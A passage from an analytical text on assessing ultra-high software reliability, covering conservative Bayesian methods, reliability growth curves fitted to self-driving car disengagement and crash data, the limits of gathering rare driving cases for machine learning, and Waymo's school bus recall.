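Since testing falls so far short, a claim of ultra-high reliability has to rest mainly on other evidence. A company might cite its development method's past success. If the method has worked on all *n* earlier projects, and the company had no prior knowledge of its chance of success, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give only 92%, and few companies know how many of their products reached ultra-high reliability.

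Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it concerns a formal description that may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini complain in a 2011 article that engineers still do not record how often supposedly proved properties turn out to be false.

The same article notes that proofs, reviews and careful development are meant to prevent or remove faults, so they support a probability that the program has no faults. They are not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Aviation standards blur this distinction. *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini) lists 69 objectives for software associated with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and 71 for software associated with 10⁻⁹. It is hard to see how two more objectives, even with stricter rules on independent checking, could justify a hundredfold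 reduction. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Daniels, 2024) quotes an aircraft development standard that denies any "direct correlation" between assurance levels and numerical probabilities.

A probability of having no faults can make a short test much more informative. Let *P*₀ be that probability, and let λ be the program's failure rate if it does have faults. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

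[*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*))] / [*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)e^(−λ*t*₀)]

Nobody knows λ, but a cautious assessor can use the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. If *P*₀ is 90%, the chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours is at least 97%, compared with 50% under complete ignorance. The chance of surviving a further period ten times as long as the test is at least 92%, compared with 9%.

In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby uses this reasoning to explain how aircraft certification could work, and credits the idea to Strigini and Povyakalo. A new aircraft model enters service in small numbers, so flight tests need to support confidence in only its first six months or so. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If something goes wrong, the operators can ground the fleet and fix the problem.

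This explanation fits practice well, but it needs a *P*₀ of around 90%, a figure that comes largely from judgment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed testing the theory by experiment. Without such tests, the explanation shows only that certification could be sound.

### Making the most cautious use of partial beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and experts can rarely supply that. They may be able to justify one or two statements, such as "I am 99% sure that this system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000." Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements and takes the worst result from all the probability distributions consistent with them.

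Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out this example in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Before testing, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of probability belongs to a system that always fails, so the expert must accept a failure probability of about one in 95 for the next demand. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst case improves to about one in 1,750. No amount of testing can improve it beyond one in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

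Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. If engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, they need 69 million fatality-free miles, not 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe. If they start with only 10% confidence in the same goal, they need 476 million. The first figure is much lower because the engineers start at 90% and need only reach 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. Without something like that, 90% confidence before testing looks very hard to defend.

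They also calculated how much of the evidence still counts after an update. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, all 69 million of the old version's miles count toward the new one. If they are only 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version drove. The requirement is this large partly because the calculation does not carry over any separate confidence that the new version meets the original safety goal.

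The method is conservative only for the claim being assessed, because the worst distribution for one claim need not be the worst for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives this warning along with general solutions for records with and without failures. These solutions assume that test results are independent, and related work found that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a very long run of successes can start to reduce confidence, because it makes it more plausible that the tests are all repeating the same result. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults.

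### Ten percent doubt about an airliner

Safety claims are sometimes wrong, and a small chance of a serious mistake can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gave a simple example at a workshop in June 2025. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one chance in 10 million of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have one chance in 100. For a passenger who knows nothing else about a new model, the risk is at most

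0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the manufacturer proved one in a trillion instead of one in 10 million, the answer would barely change.

Strigini chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates for real airliners, but smaller doubts have the same effect. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claim of one accident in a billion flights that is 99% likely to be true. If the rate could be as high as one in 1,000 when the claim is false, the reasonable bound on the accident rate is about one in 100,000 flights.

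Safe operation soon rules out the worst possibilities. In the airliner example, 1,000 flights without an accident reduce the conservative bound to about one in 25,000. The bound then falls more slowly, with each halving requiring about twice as many flights, until the bound gets close to the original claim.

A second, more modest safety argument can help from the first flight. If engineers can show that the accident rate is no worse than one in 10,000 even when their main claim is wrong, the initial bound falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) recommend such fall-back arguments in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*. For a new system, these arguments may help much more than strengthening the main claim by another factor of ten.

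Engineers can also design the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be as reliable. The original requirement for the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Extensive testing later gave high confidence that the software-based system met this weaker requirement.

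### The good record of aircraft software

Daniels and Tudor think Littlewood and Strigini were too gloomy. They write that in nearly 30 years, no passenger jet was lost because software developed to aviation's main standard failed to implement its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. At 3,000 hours a year each, they would fly about 80 million hours a year, so the record probably covers more than a billion hours. This is good evidence that the industry's methods usually work.

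The record is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's argument, which concerned what anyone can know about a particular product before it enters service. They accepted that some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. The record also combines many different programs, and the average can be good even if a few of them are bad.

The definition of success matters too. Daniels and Tudor exclude the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because the flight control software met its requirements, which made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. For a passenger, and by the definition of failure used here, the system failed. Daniels and Tudor themselves call requirements the "weak link".

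### Whether statistics apply to deterministic programs

Daniels and Tudor also object to treating software failures as random events with a constant probability. They describe a program that mishandles February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, through February 28, 2020, and fails the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would supply a million hours of testing but would probably never reveal the fault.

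The example gives good reason to be wary of constant failure rates, but it doesn't rule out using probability to describe people's uncertainty about a program's faults and future inputs. The test did not follow the operational profile, because it left out a condition that was certain to arise in use. Such mistakes make a failure-free record weaker evidence of reliability than the formulas suggest, which strengthens the case that testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Daniels and Tudor agree with that conclusion and recommend formal proof and better requirements instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that choosing between development practices still means judging which of them makes accidents less likely, which is a question about probability.

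## Growth curves fitted to self-driving cars

Engineers train some of a self-driving car's software on examples instead of writing every rule by hand, so a repair may mean retraining, which can change how the car behaves in many situations at once. Most classical growth models assume perfect repair, which is hard to reconcile with retraining. Several teams have still fitted these models to self-driving cars because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) long required companies to report their test mileage and every disengagement, when a human test driver takes over from the car.

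### Two companies, two curves

*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) uses data from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, and General Motors' Cruise, the two companies with the most test miles in California. Waymo had driven 1.4 million miles and Cruise about 141,000. The paper treats each disengagement as a failure and measures use in miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million fatality-free miles is based on a car that never changes, whereas a growth model can also use data from the miles that earlier versions drove.

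He compared Musa and Okumoto's curve with the S-shaped Gompertz curve by standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the curve and the recorded total of disengagements. Musa and Okumoto's curve had a standard error of 2.50 for Waymo and 2.47 for Cruise. The Gompertz curve fit worse, with errors of 5.70 and 7.55. This makes sense, since neither record shows the slow start that S-shaped curves allow for.

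Merkel then fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and forecast the rest. The Gompertz fit did not converge for either company. Musa and Okumoto's curve underestimated further disengagements for Waymo and overestimated them for Cruise, though Merkel judged both forecasts broadly consistent with the data. The Cruise forecast was the harder test because Cruise drove more in the later months, while Waymo cut back its driving in California.

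The fits are close partly because each monthly total includes all the earlier ones, which keeps neighboring points near each other. Merkel fitted the curves by least squares, which treats the points as independent, so his confidence intervals are probably too narrow. California miles are also an incomplete measure of the companies' debugging. Waymo was also testing in simulation, on a private track and increasingly in Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports.

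### Four companies, and a check one year later

From December 2017, companies had to give the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used the next 24 months of reports from Waymo, Cruise and two smaller companies, Pony AI and Zoox. In its model, the disengagement rate per 1,000 miles depends on the calendar date, not on how far the cars have driven. This suits companies that find many of their faults away from California's roads.

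They compared three growth formulas and a flexible curve called a spline using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, later reanalyzed the same data by month. The last column of the table gives their estimate of the monthly change in the rate, with a 95% interval calculated from their standard errors.

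| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best of the three formulas | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.08 | Gompertz | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.12 | Gompertz | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 | Weibull | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 | Musa-Okumoto | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

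Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability improved at every company except Zoox, where the fitted Musa-Okumoto curve reduced to a constant rate. Pan and colleagues agree about Cruise and Pony AI but not about Waymo. Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as expected from a Poisson process, and after they accounted for this, its decline was indistinguishable from zero. Pony AI's decline is also somewhat uncertain because all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, which made the starting rate look extremely high.

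Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto fit the Waymo data almost equally well, scoring 2,769.70 and 2,769.78 (lower is better), while the spline did clearly better than both at 2,756.21. As with ordinary software, the data were not enough to choose between a finite-failure model (Gompertz) and an infinite-failure one (Musa-Okumoto), yet the two give very different forecasts. The Gompertz curve gives one disengagement per 18,000 miles at the end of the study and roughly one per 20 million miles when extended for another eight years. The Musa-Okumoto curve could improve at most fivefold over the same eight years.

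Shorter-term forecasts from the Gompertz curves are more accurate. Assuming each company spread its mileage evenly over the following year, the curves predict one disengagement per 25,000 miles for Waymo and one per 38,000 for Cruise. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reports actual figures of 29,945 and 28,520, so Waymo did somewhat better than predicted and Cruise somewhat worse. Waymo's figure was about two and a half times its average for the previous two years, so the decline in its disengagement rate that Pan and colleagues could not confirm may well have been real, unless Waymo had moved its testing to easier conditions.

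### Eight models on one record

Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. After each of 528 disengagements, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one. The predictions differed, and u-plots, which compare predictions with outcomes, showed that most of the models were consistently biased. Goel and Okumoto's model was too optimistic, Littlewood and Verrall's was too pessimistic, and Musa and Okumoto's was the best calibrated.

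Recalibration, which corrects a model using its past errors, removed much of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together. By the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the distances follow an exponential distribution, the mean is about 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

These forecasts are stronger evidence than a close fit, but the reports for most of this period gave only monthly totals. The team had to place each month's disengagements at random along that month's miles, so the u-plots partly test a pattern the team supplied. They repeated the random placement to see how much it affected the results.

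### Software and perception

Total failures can fall even while one type of failure is not becoming rarer. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated Waymo's disengagements in San Francisco by cause. Among cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, the rate of disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies rose at first and then fell markedly after about six months. Duane's power law, which can only rise or only fall, fitted this pattern too poorly to use for forecasting.

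Disengagements caused by perception, in which the car's sensing system fails to detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement. Their rate was nearly constant over time after about 100 days, but it rose with mileage, especially beyond 18,000 miles per car.

This contrast would matter a great deal if it held generally, since perception relies heavily on machine learning, but the study is weak evidence that it does. Jäger and colleagues had no information about software versions, so they assumed that all the cars in the first group ran the same version and received updates together. They also measured time from when each car entered service. A car that joins in the fleet's third year starts with software that has already had years of debugging, so the car's age is a poor measure of the software's maturity. This is a bigger problem for the perception data, which cover cars that entered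 service at any time from April 2019 to November 2022.

### Why a falling curve does not show that a car is safe

Zhao and colleagues accept that disengagements have become rarer and that growth models can forecast them, but they reject such forecasts as evidence of safety.

Disengagements are a poor proxy for accidents. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, or because the ride is uncomfortable. The driver and the car may also both miss a dangerous situation. These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but better cars probably make drivers more trusting and less attentive. Suppose a car gets into 100 hazardous situations per million miles and its drivers take over in 99 of them. An update halves the hazards to 50, but the drivers, who now trust the car more, catch only 45. Disengagements have fallen by about 55%, while the hazards that nobody caught have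 risen from one to five.

Rewarding companies for low disengagement rates would make those rates a less reliable measure. Merkel, who was much more hopeful about growth models, also warned that if regulators set a maximum rate, companies might tell their drivers not to take over in borderline cases.

The other reason would apply even if danger could be measured perfectly. A falling trend shows that updates have helped on average, but as with ordinary software, it is weak evidence about the latest version. If the latest update made the car much worse, a growth model would keep predicting improvement until a failure came surprisingly early. Zhao and colleagues think this problem is worse for cars with large learned components. Trend forecasts could support a safety claim if engineers could show that every update reduces hazardous failures. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody has yet found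 a way to show this and that it may be infeasible, though restricting how the car learns might help.

Disengagement rates sometimes get worse. According to Consumer Watchdog, the self-driving company Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Neither these figures nor a growth curve fitted to the total would show whether Nuro's software deteriorated or its cars moved to harder routes.

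Zhao and colleagues would still use growth models to plan road tests, where a wrong forecast would waste time and money but not endanger lives. They would also accept a forecast as a basis for prior beliefs about the failure rate, which conservative Bayesian inference could combine with test results from the current version. Before a forecast could be used this way, someone would have to remove needless takeovers from the data and add the hazards that drivers missed. The model's forecasts would also need to have proved accurate at high confidence levels, which researchers have rarely checked. Only about one in 100 outcomes should fall outside a 99% bound, so even Waymo's 528 disengagements would include only about five such cases.

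California abandoned the measure in new rules, which it adopted on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers only when a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. The new data should be more relevant to safety, but researchers cannot simply use them to extend the old curves.

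### What driverless fleets can show

A car without a test driver has no disengagements of the old kind, so the main evidence is its crash record. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
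| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The company made these comparisons itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and an outside study reaches a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the road safety research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers.

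Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is low, but the evidence that it is falling is weak. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's cars had 34 such crashes in their first 96 million miles. The total through June 2026 was 79, so there were 45 in the next 175 million miles. The rate fell from 0.35 to 0.26 per million miles, but with so few crashes, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Fitting Duane's power law to the two totals gives an exponent of about 0.8, where 1 would mean no reliability growth. Waymo also expanded into new areas over this period, which could have hidden a real improvement or created a false one.

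Industry-wide data are no clearer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by the test mileage that companies reported to California. The rate declined slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Better software may also reduce crash counts only so far. Jäger and colleagues read the reports of 21 crashes that they attributed to driverless Waymos and judged the Waymo to be at fault in only five. In most of the 21, another vehicle ran into a Waymo that had stopped in traffic. Removing faults from Waymo's software would do little to prevent such crashes, so the total could level off while the software kept improving.

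Waymo has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but with many software versions instead of one. It pools their data because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and it says it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. It uses a separate evaluation to decide whether each new version is safe to release.

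The size of the fleet makes some bad updates easier to detect. Waymo's cars had driven about 221 million miles through March 2026, according to an earlier company release, so they were driving about 17 million miles a month by the spring. At the average rate to date, they would have about five airbag crashes a month. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would probably notice within a month or two. Crashes that cause serious injury or death are much rarer, with about three in the entire record. Even if an update made them ten times as common, there would be about a 15% chance of none in the first month.

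## Collecting data against rare errors in deployed machine learning

A fleet that drives millions of miles a month also records them, and engineers can use the recordings as training data. If a model makes a mistake, they can search the recordings for similar cases and retrain the model on them. Philip Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that self-driving companies have found, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many unusual situations to capture this way. He writes that they started with the theory that enough data would eventually capture them all.

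### From a logged failure to a new release

The loop starts when a car logs a failure. Engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar cases, and people or other models label what the car should have done. The engineers add these cases to the training data, then retrain, test and deploy the model. The cars then log the new version's failures.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo describe in *WOD-E2E* how they built a public data set of rare driving situations. They sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones and debris on the road, and searched them with hand-written rules and a language model that can process images. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 driven. For some scenes, experts then rated three possible five-second paths for the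 car on a scale from 0 to 10.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, shows the later steps of the loop. On September 22, 2025, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17, finishing eight weeks after the September event. The report describes a software change but does not mention retraining, so it is better evidence of the loop's timing than of its learning step.

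### Finding a case and learning from it

Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that pace, a situation that arises once in 100 million miles should turn up about once a year, and collecting 100 examples would take almost a century. Most recorded miles are also of little use. The chief executive of Motional, a robotaxi company, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of its fleet's data is helpful, Tech Brew reported.

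Engineers also need a way to recognize a rare case among millions of ordinary ones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores each element of a scene by how few images contain it:

*r*(*e*) = log[(*N* + α)/(*nₑ* + α)]

Here *N* is the number of images, *nₑ* is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps the score finite. In a million images, an object that appears in 100 of them scores about 9.2, and one that appears in half of them scores 0.7. The method adds up the scores in each image and adjusts for the number of objects.

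A score of this kind can miss rare combinations of ordinary things. One of Koopman's examples compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and in the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a movable pole. A car should stop for the fixed sign and then go, but wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it around.

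Once engineers have found a rare case, the model still has to learn it, and ordinary training gives rare cases little weight. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) writes a model's average error as

*R* = Σ *p*(*z*)*r*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of situation *z* and *r*(*z*) is the model's average error in it. If a situation has a probability of one in 100,000 and the model gets it wrong every time, correcting it lowers the average error by only 0.00001. Each term in the sum plays the part of a fault rate, since it combines how often a situation arises with how badly the model handles it. The sum ignores how much harm an error does, unless the measure of error includes it.

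### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives an example of how a heavy tail can defeat a cycle of driving, failing and fixing. A car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. In one case there are 100 equally likely kinds of surprise, and in the other there are 100,000. The table adds a few figures to Koopman's, assuming that developers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears.

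| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds that appear in a billion miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of error, the developers make ten times as many fixes but lower the car's failure rate by only 1%. Under the *k*/*t* law, doubling the test miles would halve the failure rate, but here doubling them with another billion miles would lower it by only about another 1%. Driving 100 billion miles would lower it by 63%, but would take about 960 years at two million miles a week.

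Developers can tell which situation they are in by counting how often each kind of surprise recurs. If they ran an unfixed copy of the software for the same billion miles, they would record about 1,000 surprises in either case. Each kind would appear about ten times if there were 100 kinds, but if there were 100,000, about 990 kinds would appear exactly once. In the second case, the Good-Turing estimator would correctly predict one surprise per 1.01 million miles after the fixes.

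Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides. The example also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. A model might generalize, so that training on one flooded street also helps on others. If every fix removed 100 related kinds at once, a billion miles would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.7 million, which is much better than 1.01 million but still far from 22 billion.

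*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says in its abstract that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but that cars will also need to detect when they encounter something unexpected.

### Signal and noise

In Koopman's example, a surprise can be fixed after it appears once. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that a neural network may need many more appearances. In their model, 90% of the training data come from one common situation with two correct answers, much as a driver might safely pass an obstacle on either side. Each example of this situation shows one of the two answers at random. The other 10% is spread over many rare cases, each with one correct answer. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its weights slightly after each example.

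To learn a particular rare case, the network's weights must move in a particular direction. Every appearance of the case pushes them that way, so after *T* training steps the signal is about *pT*, where *p* is the probability of the case. The common examples push the weights at random, even after the network has learned that both answers are equally likely. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √*T*, and in a space of *d* dimensions the part that falls along any one direction is smaller by a factor of √*d*. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

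*pT*/√(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

The network learns the case reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

*T* ≳ 1/(*dp*²)

With *d* = 1,000, a case with a probability of one in a million needs a billion training steps, during which it appears 1,000 times. A case ten times as rare needs 100 billion steps and appears 10,000 times.

The overall error depends on how quickly the cases become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the *i*-th most common rare case has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), with β greater than 1. If the network has learned every case before the *i*-th, the remaining error ε is the total probability of the rest, which is roughly proportional to *i*^(1−β). Writing *p* in terms of ε then gives

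*T* ≳ 1/(*d*ε^(2β/(β−1)))

The exponent is 4 when β = 2 and 10 when β = 1.25, where the tail is heavier. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the network learned each case the first time it appeared, as in Koopman's example.

| β | Data needed for error ε | Increase in data to halve the error | Increase if one appearance were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proportional to ε^(−4) | 16 times | 4 times |
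| 1.25 | Proportional to ε^(−10) | 1,024 times | 32 times |

The last column is Duane's power law again, because the probabilities fall as a power of rank. The heavy tail alone makes progress slow, and in this model the noise doubles the exponent.

The model relies on strong assumptions. The network has a single hidden layer, and the answers to the rare cases can be random, so learning one case does not help with any other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, but they report no experiment. They note that β = 1.25 gives about the slow improvement they attribute to language models, but this is weak support because a different β would have matched a different rate.

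The model also assumes that training examples arrive as often as they do in the world, but mining is meant to make rare cases more common in the training data. In the example with *d* = 1,000, suppose engineers raise the share of a one-in-a-million case to one in 10,000. The network then needs 100,000 steps instead of a billion, and the case has to appear only ten times. Engineers still have to find the case, and they can't raise the share of one they don't know about.

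Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and their article directs readers to Mobileye's own way around the problem. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion that simply collecting more data is inefficient. Readers can check the derivation themselves, but how well it describes real driving systems is an open question.

### What more data has achieved

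Measurements on driving models show that gains from ordinary data are steady but eventually begin to flatten. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As they increased computing power, model size and data together, the prediction error and the number of failures in simulated driving both fell roughly as a power law. They also fitted a power law plus a constant to each, and this matched the data significantly better for prediction error. The constant could reflect the unpredictability of traffic, limited data, or details that the perception system leaves out. A simulated run also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the constant isn't a floor on accidents.

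The point at which returns diminish depends on the model as well as the data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that models trained to imitate drivers approach a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that predicts a single path showed diminishing returns as the training data grew by up to 8,000 scenarios. A diffusion planner, which can represent several possible paths, performed slightly worse at first but improved at a constant rate as data was added.

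Developers can simulate difficult cases instead of waiting for them to happen. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) started with about 100,000 recorded driving scenes. They moved the car off its recorded path, rendered what its cameras would have seen, and used a rule-based planner or a matching human trajectory to show how to continue. Adding these cases to the training data raised scores by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of hard scenarios and 2.9 points on a broader one. Scores kept rising as they added simulated cases without adding real data. However, most scenarios in the hard benchmark were also synthetic and used the same rendering technique, which may favor models trained on its images.

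Gains can also vary by type of rare event. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), two models trained on additional rare-event data had no collisions in simulated tests with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones, but both collided in 12.5% of tests at complex intersections.

The largest savings in data come from image recognition. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generated training images that the current model found hard. On a benchmark with 100 image categories, this method needed 7.5 times fewer examples to match the accuracy of ordinary synthetic data. On one with 1,000 categories, it did slightly better with 20 times fewer. A survey, *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), notes that well-chosen training examples can make error fall faster than the usual power law.

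*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, in the setting it analyzes, keeping the hardest examples is best when data are plentiful and keeping the easiest is best when data are scarce. A self-driving company has plenty of data overall but may have only a few examples of a newly discovered hazard, so it is unclear how much this result would help.

These studies show that engineers can exceed the slow rates in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model for situations they can find, generate or vary. They are much weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought of, since the benchmarks can't contain those. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) similarly point out that a car fixed until it passes a set of simulations is free only of the faults that those simulations can find.

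### School buses after the fix

School buses should be a relatively easy case for this loop. They are common, the rule is clear, and Waymo knew about the failure. According to the recall report, the fault came from a release dated August 20, 2025, that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars already had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused this behavior before. After the update, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. The November fix gave priority to staying still.

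On December 1, two weeks after Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, that the problem was fixed, the district recorded the company's 20th citation of the school year for illegally passing a school bus (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). Waymo had also tested its software on the district's buses in December. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article reporting that the district's attempt to help train the cars did not work.

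In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

This shows that the fix did not end the failure, though it may have had some effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, so the period afterward may simply have been longer. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so rates cannot be compared. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, a claim that Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) could not check. If the claim is true, later changes may have worked, although schools were closed for part of that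 time.

The fix may also have removed the fault it targeted while other faults kept causing the same failure. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, and Austin alone had issued 20 by December 1. At least one later violation had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

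Companies can also keep their cars away from a hazard until they have a fix. After it emerged that some Waymo cars could drive into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. It restricted freeway driving after a similar problem with closed construction zones. These measures reduce the failure rate by changing the operational profile, but only for hazards the company already knows about.

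### Handing rare cases to people

Remote staff can help with situations that nobody has anticipated. Suppose a car asks for help in 90% of the situations it would otherwise get wrong, and the staff resolve 99% of those. That would prevent 89% of the failures. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, it would raise the distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to about 9 million. Fixing the surprises found in a billion miles of driving raised it to only 1.01 million.

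The 90% figure is the doubtful part. Koopman thinks robotaxis in general use currently need remote staff, but he warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not seen. A car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help. The staff must also understand the scene, which may depend on what happened before the call, and have enough time and control to act. Even then they will sometimes be wrong, and the car may be unable to detect the mistake. In Austin, the car detected its uncertainty and waited for an answer, but the remote staff gave it the wrong one.

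Ed Olson, the chief executive of May Mobility, another self-driving company, also thinks collecting every rare case won't work, but he hopes to build cars that can reason through unfamiliar situations. He told Tech Brew that a new 16-year-old driver can do this, and that cars with the same ability would need much less data. If he is right, one improvement in reasoning could remove many of Koopman's surprises at once. But it would have to work in situations missing from the training data, which are also the hardest to test.

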